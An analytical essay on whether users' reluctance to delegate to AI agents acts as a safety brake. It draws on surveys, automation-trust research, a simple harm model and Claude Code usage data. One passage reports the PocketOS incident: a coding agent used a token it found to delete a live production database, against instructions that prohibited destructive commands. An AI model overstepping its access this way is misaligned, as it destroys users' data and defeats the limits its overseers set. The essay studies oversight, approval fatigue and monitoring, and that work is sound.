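# Does users' reluctance to delegate slow the risky deployment of AI agents?

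## What it would mean for reluctance to slow risky deployment

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it do more than write answers, such as run code, send messages or spend money. People who use agents often keep some jobs for themselves and want to approve each step of others. This reluctance may work as an unplanned safety measure, but if so, product design, habit and marketing can wear it down.

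Suppose a programmer is tidying an old project with Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. In Manual mode, according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. When it stops at a command that deletes a folder, the programmer can allow or refuse the command. The prompt may also offer "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which allows this command and leaves most later decisions to a second AI model. New sessions now start in auto mode unless someone has set them otherwise, so a programmer who still sees the prompt has probably chosen to see it.

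Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about such moments and then surveyed 115. One interviewee described an agent that was running in a confined environment but asked to delete the C drive, normally the main disk of a Windows computer. This interviewee asks the agent to justify deletions and prefers to carry out the justified ones by hand. Another found the prompts self-defeating, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

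The request in the scene is an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow or deny one action before the agent takes it. Under an auto-approve setting, the agent acts without asking about each action. Allowing the deletion is a small act of delegation. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) treat delegation as involving a transfer of authority and someone who must answer for the outcome, as well as splitting a job into parts.

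Reluctance to delegate is unwillingness to let an agent act without one's approval, or to give it a task or access at all. These kinds of caution differ because an agent can't misuse a password it was never given, even if the user is inattentive, while approval prompts only protect a user who reads them. OpenAI's documentation for Codex, its coding agent, makes a similar distinction between the sandbox, which limits what the agent can technically do, and the approval policy, which sets when it must ask for approval.

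Stated reluctance, meaning what people tell a survey they would not hand over, can also differ from revealed reluctance, meaning what their settings and behaviour show. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, give a reason to expect a gap, which is that trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour, and workload, time and effort affect whether one leads to the other. Behaviour can also misrepresent what people want. Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline, and that software should not treat them as a standing preference. For counting harm, though, the approval matters whatever the reason for it.

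### Relying too much and relying too little

Research on automation gives good grounds to doubt that all reluctance is caution or that all caution is safe. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation (relying on it too much) from disuse (neglecting or underusing it). Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, sharpened the distinction by asking what a rational person would do. In their terms, ignoring an automated aid is disuse if relying on it would bring larger gains or smaller losses, and relying on it is misuse if ignoring it would turn out better.

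Lee and See give examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost part of their benefit.

Disuse of automation can persist even when people know it is more accurate than they are. In experiments that Dzindolet and colleagues describe, students looked at about 200 slides of terrain, each for three-quarters of a second, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. They saw an automated detector's answer only after giving their own. At the end, they chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the detector's on ten random slides, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer. Among students who had learned that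 the detector was far more accurate than they were, 81% still chose their own answers.

The order seems to matter. In a similar study, students saw the detector's answer first and tended towards misuse: they erred on 27% of the slides where the detector was wrong, against 13% where it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues call the evidence for this effect of order indirect, because it comes from comparing separate studies. But an approval prompt resembles the study in which students saw the answer first, because the user sees the agent's proposal before forming a view of what should happen next.

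Two habits can produce misuse. Automation complacency is monitoring a system less because it usually works, as when the programmer allows the deletion without reading the command. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. For example, the programmer notices that the folder holds the only copy of some data but allows the deletion anyway, assuming the agent has a reason. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found both habits in experts as well as novices. Practice alone did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. Complacency appeared when other tasks competed for a person's attention, as they normally do when someone answers prompts in the middle of a project. A related problem is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they answer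 many prompts.

The healthy alternative is calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the system is at the task. Lee and See also require resolution, meaning that trust should change noticeably when capability does. Someone who is equally wary of letting an agent rename photographs and letting it move money has poor resolution. Their caution about the photographs is mostly disuse and protects nobody, so showing that people hesitate is not enough to show that reluctance slows risky deployment.

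### Four tests

Whether hesitation slows *risky* deployment depends on four things that evidence can settle, at least in principle.

The first test, size, is whether people use agents for less than the agents could do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports such a gap and calls it a deployment overhang. Reluctance passes this test if people leave capable agents unused, or keep them under tight control, because they are uneasy about what the agents might do. It fails if people hand over work as fast as agents become able to do it, or if the gap has some other cause, such as cost or having no use for an agent.

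For reluctance to slow risky deployment, people have to hold back the riskier uses in particular. Tomašev and colleagues argue that irreversible tasks, such as executing a trade or deleting a database, need stricter limits than drafting an email, which a person can still correct. OpenAI describes the same principle for Codex, saying that everyday low-risk actions should be frictionless and riskier ones should stop for review. The reluctance people state seems to match risk fairly well. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access, 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files, and 56.1% would never grant the administrator rights that give control of a whole machine. Behaviour has to show the same pattern, with people delegating a smaller share of tasks as the possible damage rises. Reluctance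 fails this test if people choose one setting and leave it on for everything, or if they hold back unfamiliar tasks rather than dangerous ones.

The catch test is whether people stop harmful actions when asked to approve them. A high approval rate does not show whether they do. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but if one request in 10,000 were hazardous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of requests. The useful evidence comes from experiments that plant a dangerous request and count how many people refuse it. Reluctance passes the test if people refuse most of the dangerous requests, still do so after dozens of prompts, and let ordinary work through. The last condition matters because someone who refuses everything would catch every dangerous request but get no work from the agent.

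Finally, people will delegate more to agents over time, and probably should, but their reluctance should ease only as evidence of safety arrives. Better results in independent tests would be a good reason to relax, and a serious incident should make people more cautious again. Reluctance fails as a safeguard if it fades because of familiarity, deadlines or a change in default settings. Of the practitioners who responded to Salerno and colleagues' survey, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and one interviewee described no longer caring once the requests looked alike.

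A clean record is evidence too, but for rare hazards it is weaker than it feels. If one task in 10,000 is hazardous and tasks are independent, a user has a 99% chance of seeing no hazard in the first 100 tasks. The user would need about 30,000 clean tasks in a row to be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than one in 10,000. Few people could observe that many themselves, so a sound release has to draw on tests and pooled records.

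### A simple model of harm

The tests fit together in a rough formula:

**expected harmful actions = possible tasks × share delegated × share hazardous × (1 − catch rate)**

The share hazardous is the fraction of the tasks people actually delegate that are hazardous. The catch rate is the fraction of hazardous actions that a reviewer stops. Size concerns the second term, aim concerns the third, and catch concerns the fourth. Release concerns how all these terms change over time.

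The numbers in this example are invented. Of 1,000,000 possible tasks, 100 are hazardous, and each of those would lead to one harmful action if nobody stopped it. Hesitant users delegate 20% of the tasks, chosen without regard to risk, so 20 hazardous ones reach the agent. The users catch half of the resulting harmful actions, and 10 get through. Later they relax, delegate 40% of the tasks and catch only 10% of the harmful actions. Now 40 hazardous tasks reach the agent and 36 harmful actions get through. Doubling the delegation alone would have raised the total from 10 to 20, and weaker review accounts for the other 16.

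This changes considerably if the tasks people withhold are the hazardous ones. Suppose users withhold 95 of the 100 hazardous tasks and delegate the other five along with many harmless ones. Then even the relaxed users allow fewer harmful actions than the hesitant users did when they chose tasks without regard to risk.

| Invented case | Tasks delegated | Hazardous tasks among them | Catch rate | Harmful actions that get through |
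|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hesitant, no aim | 200,000 | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Relaxed, no aim | 400,000 | 40 | 10% | 36 |
| Hesitant, good aim | 200,000 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| Relaxed, good aim | 400,000 | 5 | 10% | 4.5 |
| Hesitant, bad aim | 200,000 | 60 | 50% | 30 |

The users in the last row delegate no more than the other hesitant users and review just as well, but they hand over 60 of the hazardous tasks, perhaps because those tasks are also tedious. In a survey of adoption, their low overall use of agents would look like caution.

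The formula counts harmful actions regardless of severity, so a lost draft and a leaked customer database count as one each. It treats its terms as independent, although more delegation can mean more prompts, and more prompts can lower the catch rate. It also leaves out what happens to the withheld tasks. People may do them by hand and make mistakes of their own. If the agent would have made fewer mistakes, withholding the task adds harm, which is another case of disuse.

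### Buying time, or just friction

On one view, users' hesitation gives safety work more time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that testing before release cannot cover everything an agent might do, because developers build agents to be flexible. Some failures will therefore appear only in use, and it is better to discover them while people delegate little and can still undo most of what agents do. A broader version of the argument is that slow adoption protects society by giving institutions time to adapt.

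On this view, delay prevents harm rather than postponing it only if agents become safer while users hold back. Suppose developers cut the hazard rate from one in 10,000 to one in 40,000 in that time. If users then relaxed exactly as before, to 40% delegated and 10% caught, the formula gives nine harmful actions getting through instead of 36. If nothing improves during the wait, the same 36 happen later. Waiting may also slow the improvement, since developers learn little about failures on tasks that nobody delegates.

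The opposing view is that hesitation mostly delays benefits and protects little. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced an alternative to constant prompting, described approval of every file write and command as a safe default, but one that stops users from starting a large task and walking away. Anthropic later criticized prompts more harshly, arguing that they require dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day and that the near-universal approval suggests many users click by reflex. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, but only 3% of individual permission requests, so they do seem able to push back when the question is worth their attention. Anthropic sells the product that becomes more useful with fewer prompts, which is a reason to want other evidence but does not make the argument wrong.

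Mitchell and colleagues, who don't sell such a product, agree with much of the diagnosis. They argue that current agents overload the people meant to oversee them and that long use erodes the skills needed for oversight. But their remedy is nearly the opposite. They want developers to add friction at well-chosen points, and employers to train overseers and rotate them before they tire.

Most of this dispute is about how often users catch risky actions when an agent prompts them for approval. Even if users review those prompts poorly, withholding access could still work. A programmer who has never given an agent the password to the company's live database does not need to be alert at the hundredth prompt to keep the database safe. If reluctance does slow risky deployment, it more likely does so through withheld access than through review, and only for as long as people keep withholding the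 right things.

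## What people and companies say they will hand over to agents

Withholding access from agents protects people only if they withhold the right things, and surveys can show what they intend to withhold. Several times in 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat asked its readers whether their organizations let AI agents change the live software that customers use without a person checking first. These companies rely instead on automated evaluations, which are tests that software runs and scores. In July, 75% of respondents at organizations that deploy agents said they already allowed this for certain changes or were building towards it within a year. In August the figure was 56%, as Plumb reported in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (2026). The share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

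A fall of 19 points in a month is large, but there are reasons to treat it cautiously. The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of whom worked at organizations with agents. July's had 108, according to Renascence's summary of the results. The respondents were separate groups of volunteers from among VentureBeat's readers and panel members, so the surveys can't show whether any particular company changed its mind. If both had been random samples, the margin of error on the difference would be roughly 12 points either way, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the fall. But self-selection adds an error that nobody can calculate.

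The mix of respondents also changed, with final purchasing decision-makers rising from 44% of the July group to 53% of the August group. Among those buyers alone, the share fell from 88% to 61%. They were more permissive than respondents overall in both months, so having more of them should have raised the August figure. A bigger concern is that the share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Companies rarely adopt a tool that fast, so the August respondents may have come from different kinds of companies.

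The cause is unknown too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a call to slow frontier AI on September 12, too late to influence answers given in August. Bad experience is a likelier cause. Of the August respondents whose organizations test agents before release, 61% said that at least one agent or AI feature had passed the tests in the previous 12 months and then failed in front of customers. Keeping final approval with a person is a sensible response to such failures. But they were already common when companies seemed more relaxed. Renascence gives the share reporting them as 50% in June and 49% in July, though those figures may be based on a different group of respondents.

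Spending plans hardly changed either. In August, 30% of respondents expected human review to be their fastest-growing reliability investment, compared with 31% in July. That share would probably have risen if many companies had just decided to keep their reviewers. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) found that about two-thirds of 157 enterprises allowed unreviewed changes or were building towards them in June, so the share seems to have risen from June to July before falling in August.

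The 56% includes 24% who are still building towards allowing unreviewed changes. Even by the permissive July standard of what counts, only 32% of these organizations allowed any by August, and they did so only for specific low-risk agents or changes.

### Why the surveys disagree

Results from other surveys differ so much that they can't all be measuring the same thing. *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), by the business publication PYMNTS, draws on a May survey of 60 technology executives at US companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. No company fully allowed agents to act on their own. Every wholesaler, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms limited them to looking things up. But *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with over $500 million in revenue. More than half said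 their AI could act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without human approval.

Much of this gap comes from wording. The larger survey covered five categories of AI, including predictive analytics and robotic process automation, software that repeats fixed steps such as copying invoices into a ledger. A manager could truthfully say yes because of a script that has run for ten years. PYMNTS asked specifically what access companies give to agents. The PYMNTS sample is also tiny. If the three industries had about 20 respondents each, the 5% of retailers that let agents carry out actions with human approval would be one company.

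Companies report the least trust in agents when the question is worded most strictly. In a July 2025 survey of 603 leaders by Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, reported by Fortune (2025), only 6% said their companies fully trust agents to run core business processes autonomously. To count in that 6%, a respondent had to accept "fully", "core" and "autonomously" together. Few of the others refused outright: 43% trusted agents with limited or routine tasks, 39% with supervised or noncore work, and 8% with nothing. *'But is that real work?'* (Kulp, 2025) reports that 86% of the same respondents said their companies planned to invest more in agents over the next two years. This is consistent with low trust, since a company can spend heavily on agents that it supervises. The survey is also more than a year old, a long time for a judgement about what agents can do.

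Answers also vary with the respondent's role. *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 90% of companies want to move towards autonomous IT operations, while 77% say their organization hesitates to let AI make an operational decision without approval. The technical specialists who run these systems favoured supervision more than business and IT leaders did. In VentureBeat's survey, the buyers who sign for purchases were also the more permissive group. People seem to want more autonomy for agents when they are less involved in fixing the agents' mistakes, although these two surveys are thin support for a general rule.

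Developers fall in between. *85% Reject an AI Boss* (Meyers, 2026) describes Stack Overflow's May 2026 pulse survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, in which 59% used agents, nearly double the share a year before. But 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked them from making unapproved changes to the system. Meyers also reports a poll of newsletter readers in which only 3.5% would give an agent broad access to their work computer with approval just for sensitive actions. That poll was voluntary, so it mostly reflects the views of people interested enough to answer a poll about AI. At the other end, 61% of the 501 US leaders in a Deloitte survey expected most of their agents to be largely autonomous within four years. Deloitte included only organizations that were at least piloting agents, which left out the most reluctant ones.

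Consumers report less delegation than companies do. EY's *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* reports that 16% of more than 18,000 people in 23 countries had used AI that acts on their behalf in the previous six months. EY treats this as the start of a rapid shift. The figure could equally mean that most people hold back or that they had no occasion to use such a system, because the survey question doesn't distinguish between the two.

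Companies with something to sell also produced or sponsored many of these surveys. Workato, which sponsored the 6% survey with Amazon Web Services, sells software that connects and automates business systems, and Kulp notes its interest in pitching the coordination of agents as a solution. Dynatrace, which sells observability tools that record what software is doing, reports that people verify 69% of agents' decisions and concludes that observability makes this oversight effective. EY sells assurance services, and its report quotes an executive from that business saying that people want assurance. Pogorelec's article on the 3,600 managers names no sponsor, but it quotes the chief executive of Avanade, an IT consultancy.

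The best customers for these sellers are companies that want to use agents but don't trust them enough to do so without help. The figures may well be accurate, but sponsors have a reason to ask about both ambitions and worries, and most organizations will admit to some of each.

### Does the hesitation follow risk?

Surveys about autonomy in general can't show whether people hold back dangerous tasks in particular. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It surveyed 289 US adults with experience of AI about 45 everyday tasks in nine areas of life, such as travel, health and money. Each person saw one randomly chosen task from each area, giving 2,601 answers. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. Because the question assumes the system is capable, the answers mostly reflect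 whether people want it to act.

People wanted to hand over the entire task in 15.0% of answers and none of it in 16.0%. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task), travel scored highest at 2.40 and mental health and emotional support lowest at 1.51. Willingness to delegate did not consistently fall as risk rose. Creative work scored 1.93, about the same as medicine and physical health at 1.95, although mistakes in medicine can do much more harm. Communication had the largest share of answers for full delegation, 25.3%, even though people cannot reliably take back a message once someone has read it. In personal finance, 17.0% of answers were for full delegation and 18.7% for none.

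Wheeler and colleagues then tested which factors predicted willingness to delegate, adjusting each for the others. Each extra point of trust in the agent, on a five-point scale, was associated with about half a point more willingness. People were also more willing to delegate a task if they had already used AI for it, and slightly less willing if they feared that automation would make life less fulfilling. Neither privacy concerns nor the task's effect on other people's well-being predicted willingness.

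This suggests that people's reluctance is poorly aimed at dangerous tasks, but the aim may be better than it looks. If people trust an agent less *because* a task is dangerous, adjusting for trust hides part of the effect of danger. The researchers also chose tasks to cover ordinary life and did not vary risk systematically, and each task received fewer than 60 answers on average. The study does show fairly well that some hesitation protects enjoyment and a sense of authorship. Someone who wants to write their own songs has no reason to become less reluctant when agents become safer, but their reluctance prevents little harm.

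People can also trust a system and still want to check it. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) showed 56 engineering students in Milan seven short videos of everyday activities. For each video, the students answered a question about the order of events, saw an answer presented as an AI system's, rated their trust, and chose how they would handle a similar video in future. Across 392 trials, they chose to use the AI and verify its output in 58.7%, to refuse its help in 29.1%, and to delegate fully in 12.2%. Even when they gave one of the two highest trust ratings, they chose to verify its output or refuse its help 79.3% of the time.

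The students stated only what they intended to do. None had to do the checking they promised, and a wrong summary of a household video would have hurt nobody, so the study cannot show whether people are more reluctant to delegate riskier tasks. With each successive task, the odds that a student would choose a more permissive option rose by about 22%, while trust showed no such trend. At that rate, the odds would be about 3.3 times as high by the seventh task as at the first. Chiatti and colleagues treat the result as exploratory because the plausible range for each step runs from 2% to 45% and the students may have been getting tired. Even if fatigue is the explanation, the result is a warning, because tired users also hand over more without evidence that it is safe.

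The best evidence on whether people are more reluctant to delegate riskier tasks comes from a much smaller study, in which people watched an agent act. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science undergraduates did five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. The documents were fake and the email account was a test account. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

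| Task given to OpenClaw | Stakes, as rated by the researchers | Trust | Wish to approve first |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | Low | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Pick the right file to submit as an assignment | High | 3.80 | 2.40 |

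The email stands out, although the researchers gave the assignment higher stakes. For the assignment, OpenClaw only identified the file, so the student could still check it before submitting. The email had already been sent, and another person would see it. Students seem to have reacted to whether they could still step in. Tomašev and colleagues similarly recommend treating irreversible tasks more strictly. Pochampally and colleagues note that the two tasks differ in several ways. The email also got the lowest rating for success, 3.70, so some students may have wanted a preview because the draft was poor.

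They call the students' reaction delegation regret: the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without approval. All 20 students named the missing confirmation as the riskiest part of the email task. "It was scary to see it send out emails on my behalf", one wrote. But the task they gave the agent included sending the email, and one student acknowledged having asked for that. The students became cautious only after the agent had sent the email. Even a strong preference for approving actions can fail to prevent them if the product does not require confirmation.

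### After something goes wrong

PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms, had a far more damaging version of the same problem. The AI Incident Database entry *Railway API* dates it to April 24, 2026. The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume, which held the live database. It found an access token, a kind of password for programs, on the user's machine and used it to send the deletion request to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. "It took 9 seconds," the founder, Jer Crane, wrote, and the backups seemed to be gone too.

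Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes a 30-hour outage, during which Crane helped customers reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The company worked from a three-month-old backup until Railway recovered the data two days later. Cursor's instructions had prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless the user asked for them.

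Ordinary reluctance could not have helped much here, because nobody saw an approval prompt and so nobody had the chance to refuse. PocketOS had assigned the agent to the test environment rather than the live one, as a cautious user should. But the token gave access to everything in the account, and holding back a task does little good if the agent still has the access to do it. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab concedes that narrower tokens existed and that the product did not make it obvious which one to choose.

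The responses focused on technical safeguards. Crane, who blamed Railway more than Cursor, asked for stricter confirmations, tokens with a limited scope and better backups. Railway extended the 48-hour grace period for deletions made through its dashboard to deletions requested by programs. This is a good fix because it protects users who never read a prompt, but it is not a sign of greater hesitation about agents. In the same post, Abdelwahab promotes Railway's own agent and its tools for connecting other companies' agents.

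It is harder to establish whether incidents make companies in general more careful. No survey connects the PocketOS deletion to later decisions, and VentureBeat's figures moved towards less review between June and July, soon after the deletion. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* reports that, in July, the organizations that had seen an agent pass its tests and then fail were the most likely to be removing people from the process. Renascence's headline puts the share at 85%. This is probably because companies that use agents most have more failures and are also further along in automating review, but a single survey cannot separate the effect of heavy use from the effect of failure. Still, the pattern makes it doubtful that one bad experience reliably puts a company off.

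There is better evidence that companies withdraw an agent after it fails. *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*, published by the University of Georgia, describes a survey of 2,527 senior decision-makers by Sinch, which sells communications software. It found that 74% of their enterprises had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing agent after launch, most often because it exposed customer data. The share was 81% among enterprises with the most mature governance, perhaps because they notice more problems. However, a rollback may last only a few hours, and the figure doesn't show whether companies gave the next agent less freedom.

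Individuals do seem to become less permissive when they see mistakes. In the Milan study, students in the groups that received deliberately wrong answers had about one-sixth the odds of choosing a more permissive option, after adjustment for other factors. The groups were small and uneven, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The students also saw the errors themselves in their own task, whereas most users of coding agents only read about PocketOS, if they heard of it at all.

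### Size and aim

Stated reluctance is large enough to matter, but only part of it comes from unease. People report giving agents less autonomy than the products offer, and in several surveys they cite unease as a reason. Other reasons are practical. In the survey on IT operations, 41% of companies said their systems were prepared for autonomous operation, and only 17% had a unified view of their networks, applications and devices. Respondents to the Workato survey named security and privacy (31%) and the quality of output (23%) as obstacles, but 22% said their business processes weren't ready for automation. Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* blames what it calls a trust tax, the cost of logging every autonomous action well enough to defend it to an auditor. A company with no fear of agents would still have to pay that cost, and if logging became cheap, it would hand over more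 work even if it had learned nothing new about safety.

Some of the reluctance may last a long time. In a Quinnipiac University poll that Meyers describes, 1,397 US adults considered a medical AI proven more accurate than humans at reading scans. Only 3% wanted the AI alone to read theirs, and 81% wanted an AI and a human together. Better test results won't quickly change a preference like that. Where the human adds nothing, insisting on one is a rather expensive form of disuse.

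People's reluctance to delegate is only partly aimed at the riskier tasks. The students wanted to approve the email they couldn't take back, and companies that skip review say they start with low-risk changes. In a survey of AI engineers that Meyers cites, 90% of teams using agents let them write data, but 65% did so only with a human in the loop. EY's respondents were more open to an AI that applies discounts at checkout (36%) than to one that books doctor's appointments (21%). But their answers didn't consistently follow risk, since 30% would accept a home security system that locks the doors and notifies the authorities by itself. In the same survey, 11% said they had let AI manage their finances and carry out banking tasks without intervention in the previous six months. That is high compared with the 16% who had used any AI that acts for them, if people understood the two questions in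 the same way.

People direct their caution best at actions they can picture, such as sending a message or deleting a file. The interviews and survey by Salerno and colleagues are consistent with this, since practitioners were wary of deletion and administrator rights when asked about them by name. In practice, nobody asks about each permission. The token on the PocketOS machine had given full access since the day someone created it, and asking people what they were willing to delegate would not have revealed that.

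## How much freedom Claude Code users give the agent over time

Usage records can show permissions that no survey covers. For its February 2026 study of autonomy, Anthropic drew on millions of interactions from Claude Code and from its public API, which other companies use to build products on Claude models. It could follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish. On the API, it could see only individual tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message, and it sampled 998,481 of them. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the conversations, so a Claude model read and sorted them.

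The study's main measure for Claude Code was turn length, the time from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. Only the longest turns changed much. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly.

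Anthropic suggests that the fall came partly from new users, since the number of people using Claude Code doubled between January and mid-February. If the newcomers took as many turns as the existing users, and none of theirs ran long, the longest 0.1% of all turns would be the longest 0.2% of the existing users' turns. The 99.9th percentile would then drop even though nobody had changed their habits. Because this measure depends so heavily on who is in the sample, it describes a few enthusiasts and is a poor guide to the typical user.

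A long turn may also contain little work. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* used telemetry from companies running Claude Code in spring 2026 and found a median turn of one minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. In a small sample of the longest runs, one agent had spent over three hours waiting for an automated build and test process. Another was checking something every ten minutes and producing no output. The companies in this data differ from Claude Code's users as a whole, so the difference between Anthropic's 45 minutes and these 94 isn't evidence that turns got longer.

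### The deployment overhang

Part of Anthropic's evidence for a deployment overhang, in which models could handle more autonomy than people give them, is that the longest turns lengthened smoothly across model releases. If capability alone determined how long the agent worked, they should have jumped with each new model. But a few months later, Jellyfish Research found that the 99.9th percentile turn length spiked above 150 minutes during early adoption of Claude Opus 4.7 before settling near 90. That looks more like people testing what a better model can do than gradually getting comfortable with an old one.

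The rest of the case is a comparison with results from METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. But the five hours is how long a person takes, and an agent may be faster. If an agent needs 20 minutes for such a task, a 42-minute turn could contain ten hours of human work, and there would be no gap. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says the estimate is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously. It adds that the human times are probably too long, because the people who did the tasks had less context than professionals have in their own jobs.

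The estimate is also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, according to the LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot*. A model can also fail half the time in a test without harming anyone, whereas a user has to clean up after its failures. Anthropic acknowledges that the two measures are not directly comparable, so the comparison is only suggestive.

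Even a real gap might have little to do with reluctance. Someone who asks for a small correction has no reason to let the agent run for an hour, and small requests probably explain most of the 45-second median. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* examines why AI systems that can do hour-long tasks in tests have not automated more everyday work, such as writing emails. It attributes this partly to underuse, but more to limits on what the systems can do. The companies that describe an overhang also gain if customers believe in it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, promote much the same idea.

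People have begun handing agents much bigger jobs. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's records to study requests to Codex from a sample of individual accounts. In December 2025, 35.4% of active users sent at least one request that would take an experienced person an hour or more. By May 2026, 70.2% did. For requests that would take at least eight hours, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. A model estimated these times from the text of the requests. Heavier use may account for some of the rise, because people who send more requests have more chances to include a large one. The figures also don't measure how closely people supervised the work.

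Johnston and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of individual accounts active on ChatGPT or Codex in the four weeks to June 11, 2026 had used Codex. In organizations the share was 17.3%. People therefore use agents far less than they could, but we can't tell from these records how much of the gap comes from unease about delegating.

### Trust and its rivals

The strongest evidence that individuals give the agent more freedom over time comes from comparing users with different amounts of experience. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic suggests that users gradually come to trust the agent, and that experienced users stop approving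 each action but watch the agent and step in when needed.

A more mundane explanation is that many users never liked the default, which at the time required them to approve each action. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the rise may come from people adjusting the product to suit them. A gradual rise is consistent with this, because if each person changes the setting once, but at different times, the average across thousands of people still climbs smoothly.

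Selection could produce the same curve even if no one changed how they used auto-approve. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study came out five months later, so reaching 750 sessions took an average of about five a day. Casual users appear only at low session counts, and the heavy users who remain at high counts may have been permissive from their first week. Following the same people from their first session would settle the question, but this curve pools everyone who reached each session count.

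The work people do with Claude Code also changed. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Over that period, the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%. The estimated value of the average session, based on what freelancers charge for similar work, rose by 27%. Bigger jobs need more steps, which makes approving every step impractical, so people may turn off approval prompts because of the task rather than because they feel differently about the agent.

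The same data give a rough idea of how much the task matters. In sessions where the user seemed to be a novice in the subject, each prompt set off about five actions. In expert sessions it set off 12, or 140% more. After Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each of the four steps from novice to expert came with 9% more actions, or about 40% in all. Differences in the work and in who was doing it therefore seem to explain much but not all of the gap. Expertise here means knowledge of the subject, so an expert in accounting may be new to Claude Code.

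Fatigue is harder to separate from trust because both grow with each session and lead to fewer prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ways users avoid constantly approving permission prompts. They can run the agent in a sandbox, or they can start it with an option that disables every prompt, which the paper calls unsafe in most situations. Usage records don't show whether someone chose the second option out of exhaustion or confidence.

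Salerno and colleagues asked practitioners for their reasons in interviews and a survey. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 57.0% were more likely to grant a request when they trusted the tool or its vendor, and 31.8% paid less attention after an agent had performed reliably several times. These answers roughly match the accumulated trust that Anthropic describes. But 42.1% sometimes cut short or skipped their review of the agent's reasoning because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee, describing a job due in three hours, said "I'm not going to read anything".

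A larger share of the survey's respondents, 82.2%, were also more willing to grant permission when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment. This reason requires little trust in the agent, and dropping the permission prompts there can be sensible because the agent has little to damage. Respondents could choose several answers, so we can't rank these motives from the survey. I don't expect any one of them to explain the whole curve, and the practitioners' answers suggest that the same person often has two or three.

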